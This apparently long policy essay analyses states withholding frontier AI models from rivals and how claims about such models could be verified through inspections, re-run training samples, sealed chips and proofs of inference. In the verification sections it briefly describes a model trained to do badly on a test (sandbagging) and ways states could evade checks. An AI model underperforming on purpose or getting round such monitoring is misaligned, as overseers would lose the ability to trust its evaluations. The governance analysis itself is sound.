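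Ding argues that the United States overtook Britain in the late nineteenth century by spreading machine tools and interchangeable parts across its industries. Germany led in chemicals but gained less. In the 1980s many people expected Japan to overtake the United States because it was ahead in consumer electronics and memory chips. Japan never did, which Ding attributes to computers spreading further through the American economy. In each case the winner had trained large numbers of ordinary engineers who could apply the new technology.

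If AI follows this pattern, a few months of exclusive use will hardly affect the balance of power, and a state that restricts its best model to a few agencies will slow its own industries down. But Ding's argument is mainly about use at home, so it is compatible with a state withholding its weights from foreigners, provided its own firms can use the model freely. The June directive did not meet that condition, because American firms lost access to the models too.

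Two uses of AI don't fit Ding's pattern well. One is espionage, because a spy agency can use a model to find software flaws without waiting for factories to adopt AI. It can break into a rival's networks within weeks, and a lead of six to nine months is long enough to steal a great deal. The other is AI research, where a lead can speed up further progress. On METR's figures for Anthropic, six to nine months of exclusive use might add four to six months of progress, and more if models start doing research with less human help.

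The Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* replies that the race has no finish line. Competitors copy each advance, and even the American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only four years. So far the evidence favours this view on general ability, since Chinese companies keep following within months. It is less reassuring about hacking, where Mythos has kept its lead longer.

A short lead in AI hacking ability also matters to countries that aren't competing to build the best models. Woodward and Rogoyski accept that an older model is good enough for much defensive work, such as sorting alerts or reviewing code. But they call it "a floor, not parity", because the best models are quickly getting better at hacking, and attackers gain some of that ability by getting around safeguards or using open weights.

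### Does the market go to whoever still publishes?

After June, many people argued that the US government had handed customers to China. CEPA, a Washington think tank, wrote that European and Asian customers were turning to less erratic suppliers, and that open models appeal partly because no country can suddenly ban them. This is plausible because a firm that has suddenly lost access to a model will want one that can't be taken away.

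The timing suggests that other causes mattered more than the directive. Cheung and Wang report that downloads of Chinese open models first overtook those of American ones in 2025, well before the directive. Moonshot's income from hosted access reportedly tripled after it released Kimi K3 in July, but the model was very good and cheap. The cut-off lasted less than three weeks, and it probably made foreign governments distrust American access without causing many customers to switch right away.

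The claim also depends on a rival continuing to publish model weights, and China is now less certain to do so. Its draft export rules have had very little effect on foreign users so far. But Alibaba did not release the weights of its latest flagship model, and Meinhardt and Nong (2025) had already warned in *Beyond DeepSeek* that Beijing's support for open models might not last.

If Beijing did stop releases, users of Chinese weights would have few replacements as good. Meta, Google and Nvidia publish models, but they trailed the Chinese ones in coding and general tests in August, according to Takshashila Institution's *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026). Mistral has since published a model with a trillion parameters. Many users would probably go back to hosted American models, and China would lose the influence it had gained by giving its models away.

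How much a power loses by withholding its models depends on what the other power does. If one restricts access while the other publishes, customers can switch to the published models. If both restrict access, neither loses many customers to the other, so each has less reason to keep access open. The harm then falls mostly on the countries that depend on their models, and smaller suppliers such as Mistral gain some business.

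Countries that depend on foreign models can limit the damage from losing access. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend using at least two suppliers, preferably from different powers, and keeping an open model on local machines as a reserve. Governments should also practise switching to the reserve, so that another cut-off would slow a ministry down without stopping it. The US government gave its own security agencies similar instructions in its June memorandum.

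## Can a state reassure its rivals without handing over the weights?

A rival power wants to know what a withheld model can do and what its owner uses it for. The owner may want to share this, especially if the rival fears something worse than the truth. But the rival has little reason to believe a claim it can't check, and an inspection thorough enough to check it might reveal the weights or the methods used to produce them. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff and see it as the central political challenge for some agreements on AI.

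Suppose state A has withheld a frontier model and tells state B that it didn't train the model for offensive cyber work. B could divide this claim into four checks, following Baker and colleagues in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. It would need to confirm that the weights came from the data and code A declares, that those data and code contain nothing meant to teach hacking, that A's known data centres did no other large training run in the meantime, and that A has no hidden data centres.

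### Declaring sites and large runs

A starts by listing its large data centres, the chips in each, and every job that used thousands of chips for months. Baker and colleagues leave out smaller jobs to avoid intruding on ordinary users. For the training run, A also gives B digital fingerprints of the data, the code and the copies of the weights saved along the way, so A can't swap the files later without B noticing.

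Inspectors then visit the sites and count the chips. Seven of the eight treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include on-site inspectors. Six allow challenge inspections, which one side can demand when it suspects a violation.

These visits would confirm that the chips are where A says they are, but not what they had computed, because a rack looks the same to a visitor whether it is training on novels or on working exploits. Measurements help a little. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports that software can distinguish AI training from other work with 95% accuracy from signals such as power use and network traffic. That result comes from cooperative data centres, and nobody has systematically tested the method on an operator trying to fool it. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) measured the electric current of a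 single Nvidia H200 chip. Even a perfect version of either method would show B only that A was training something.

### Re-running samples of a declared run

B can learn more by having part of the training run repeated. During training, A saves checkpoints at regular intervals and sends B a fingerprint of each. A recording device can also fingerprint and time-stamp everything that enters or leaves the cluster, as *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes. A must later show that its declared jobs account for all that traffic.

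After the run, B picks some intervals at random. For each one, A loads the starting copy, the data and the code into a small data centre that both states have inspected and guard together. The machines there repeat the calculation and compare the result with the next saved copy. B learns only whether the two match.

A doesn't have to repeat much of the run. If a share f of the intervals is false and B checks k of them, the chance of catching at least one is

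P = 1 − (1 − f)^k

If A falsified 1% of the run, 300 checks would catch it 95% of the time. In a run of 100,000 intervals, that means repeating 0.3% of the work. But the method requires a repeated calculation to give the same answer, and AI chips don't always do that, so A's engineers would have to control the small differences.

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a system that splits the work into even smaller pieces. It records what passes between blocks of the model's layers, so a secure processor can later rerun one block without the others. The system is meant for customers who pay a company to adapt a model they can't see, and their position is close to B's.

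Re-running the training could confirm that the declared data and code produced the weights. A program in the shared facility could then search the data for exploit code without showing the data to B. But a model can learn a good deal about hacking from ordinary programming material and public reports of software flaws, so A could truthfully say that it hadn't trained the model for cyberattacks and still have a model that is very good at hacking. A could also retrain the model afterwards on a small number of chips. Aarne and Petrie (2025) warn in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that a few compromised chips are enough to break rules on this kind of retraining.

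B might therefore prefer to test the finished model. The shared facility could run B's hacking test on A's model without showing B the weights or A the questions. A could cheat by submitting a weaker model than the one it uses. Cryptography can prove that an answer came from a particular model, but this takes hundreds of seconds per question for models with billions of parameters, according to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026). Frontier models have trillions. The paper proposes a faster method that checks only a random sample of the calculation.

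A could also train the model to do badly on the test. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues call this a very difficult open problem in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025).

### Building the checks into the chips

Petrie and colleagues would build much of this verification into the hardware. They would seal each AI chip in an enclosure with a second processor, whose design anyone could examine, and send all the chip's data through it. The second processor would record the chip's work and sign statements about it with a secret key. Thousands of chips could combine their records into one statement, for example that a model took less than 10^26 operations to train, without revealing the exact figure. Opening the enclosure would erase the key and could also blow tiny fuses that ruin the chip.

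The same hardware could enforce rules. It could block a very large training run until several states had approved it, or stop working if its owner skipped an update.

Each state would worry that the other had built in a secret way around the checks. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each side could make the enclosures for the other side's chips, so that both have a reason to make them well. They also suggest taking apart about one in every thousand finished devices. By the formula above, that would catch a batch of 1,000 doctored chips 63% of the time.

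With such chips, A could prove how much computing went into its model and that its other sealed chips had done no large training run, but it couldn't prove what the model was for. Petrie and colleagues give a very similar example, in which someone uses the chips to look for software flaws and the chips can't show whether the aim is to repair or exploit them.

### A copy that the rival can use but not open

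A could go further and let B run the model in B's own data centre, with the weights encrypted so that only particular sealed chips there could unlock them. B could then use the model as much as it liked but couldn't copy the weights or remove the safeguards. A couldn't see B's questions. It also couldn't take the model back, which is why Petrie and colleagues call this access irrevocable.

B would learn far more from months of private use than from one test, but it still wouldn't know whether A used the same version or had switched off the safeguards in its own copy. The offer would also give B much of what A had been withholding, and would reassure B mainly by ending A's period of exclusive use.

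B could also distil the model. American companies can close accounts used for this, but A couldn't see it happening. A could have the chips limit how many answers they give, though a strict limit would make the access less useful to B.

Aarne and Petrie expect leading and lagging states to want different guarantees. A lagging state would prefer one that preserves the balance of power, such as shared models or a veto over each other's largest training runs. A leader would rather promise that its AI won't threaten anyone's sovereignty, for example by undermining nuclear deterrents, because that lets it keep its lead. A's promise about cyber work is the second kind, which is harder to check because nobody can list every dangerous use in advance.

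### How soon any of this could work

The researchers who propose these methods are mostly frank about how far off they are.

| Method or rule | Estimate of readiness | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews | Usable with little preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work | Baker and colleagues |
| Telling training from other work by outside signals | Usable now if the operator cooperates | Ansari |
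| Re-running samples and recording traffic | A determined state could get around them until research advances | Baker and colleagues |
| Counting operations on the chip | 18 months to four years to develop, then four more to spread | Ansari |
| Sealed chips with a second processor | Could take several years | Petrie and colleagues |
| Rules for data-centre computing in general | Not checkable today, checkable after five years of serious effort | Harack and colleagues |
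| Rules for AI-enabled weapons | Very limited today, limited after five years | Harack and colleagues |

On Ansari's figures, chips that count their own operations would be widespread in five and a half to eight years. He notes that chip-making is likely to stay concentrated in a few companies for about that long, which would make it possible to put such hardware in every new chip. He also accepts imperfect security, arguing that the hardware only has to make tampering evident afterwards, as the International Atomic Energy Agency's checks do for nuclear material.

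The methods that are ready now rely on people. For example, an engineer in A willing to risk speaking out could tell B or an international body about a secret hacking project that no chip could reveal.

### Hidden sites, leaks and classified work

These checks cover only the chips that A has declared. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as the computing power needed for a violation falls, finding hidden capacity is the first part of an agreement to fail. Aarne and Petrie add that A could report some chips as lost and move them to a secret site. A could plausibly deny this only if chips do sometimes go missing. If chips needed a regularly renewed licence to keep running, the issuer could refuse to renew it for any chip reported lost.

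Inspections are more likely to leak the methods than the weights. Suppose the shared facility's outgoing connection carries only one kilobit a second. At one byte per parameter, copying a model the size of Kimi K3 would take about 700 years. Sending a page of roughly 3,000 characters describing a new training method would take 24 seconds. B's inspectors could also memorize a method and take that knowledge home.

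Classified use is the hardest case. If A's intelligence service runs the model, its questions would reveal its targets, so A won't let anyone record them. A can refuse a check, and B would then have to decide whether the refusal was an admission. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear agreements can treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation. But a state that withholds a model in order to spy can't truthfully make A's claim, and better checks would only expose it.

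Even an honest state might later be tempted to cheat. Aarne and Petrie model this with a simple comparison. Count the present balance of power as 1, the value of winning a renewed race as v, the chance that the first to cheat wins as p, and the chance of a disaster for everyone as c. If losing and disaster both count as zero, cheating pays when

(1 − c) × p × v > 1

With p at 0.75 and v at 1.5, both states keep the agreement if they think the chance of disaster is above about 11%, close to the 10% that Aarne and Petrie give. If a well-hidden start raised p to 0.9, that threshold would rise to 26%. A government that thinks AI is fairly safe, or that badly wants to win, would cheat.

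Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, adds that an agreement to pause development weakens over time. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the longer it lasts, the faster a state that cheats would reach the frozen frontier and the less time others would have to respond. In Gan's worked example, cooperation can last until month 18.9, or until month 31.8 if the cost of monitoring is halved, so the cost of checks matters as well as their reliability.

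### What the United States and China have agreed

States can also take simpler steps without a treaty. They can share test results, warn each other when a model gains a dangerous new ability, or let their government institutes test models together. Shared test results would be weak evidence for A's claim because A would choose what to show. Joint testing would be stronger evidence, though it could still miss abilities that A had trained the model to hide. Warnings wouldn't confirm the claim, but they would make a new ability less alarming. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1988 to warn each other before long-range missile tests for much the same reason.

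Some of this already happens among allies. British and American government institutes, for instance, published a joint assessment of the hacking skills of Kimi K3, a Chinese company's model. The Chinese government did not take part.

So far, Washington and Beijing have mostly talked. In May, Beijing confirmed that the two governments would hold a formal dialogue on AI (South China Morning Post, *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms*, 2026). The first session took place in September, as part of trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Later that month, Trump and Xi agreed in Washington to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold another session in November. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing crises between their armed forces (Wu, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, Associated Press, 2026).

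The channel could matter for a case like A's. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who asks how either government would convince the other that an AI agent in its infrastructure wasn't a deliberate attack. A phone line would let A quickly deny an attack, but B would still have no way to check. An investor quoted in the same article asks whether the agreement defines an "incident" and who would answer at each end.

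Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. That would mean sharing methods, which is easier than sharing results. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human involved. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement after the talks mentioned this. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the agreement would work. Like A's claim, the agreement is a promise about use that the other side can't check.

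No public report of a separate November session of the dialogue had appeared by early December. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami this month, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks an arms control treaty for AI is very unlikely for the foreseeable future. Nothing agreed so far would let either government examine a model the other is withholding.

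### Showing a limit without showing everything

A might refuse even a perfect check, because proof that its model is harmless could also show that it is weak. Khrushchev had this problem with his missiles. The race models give another reason for caution, since two states that know they are almost level may drop their safety precautions.

A state could reassure its rivals by proving a limit without revealing the exact figure. Around 1960, proof that the Soviet Union had fewer than 100 long-range missiles would have calmed Americans who feared hundreds. It wouldn't have revealed that there were only a handful, or even that the United States was ahead. A state could use sealed chips to prove a similar limit on a model, such as a score below 60 out of 100 on a hacking test. A rival would learn that the worst case was false, but not whether the score was 20 or 59. A government that was bluffing,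 as Khrushchev was, would still refuse to provide such proof.

With selective disclosure, A could pick a test on which its model happens to do badly, so B would need to choose the test or agree on it beforehand. Also, if B knows that A could easily prove a score below 60 and A says nothing, B will assume that the score is higher. Today A can still blame its silence on the risk of leaks, because no method is good enough to rule them out.
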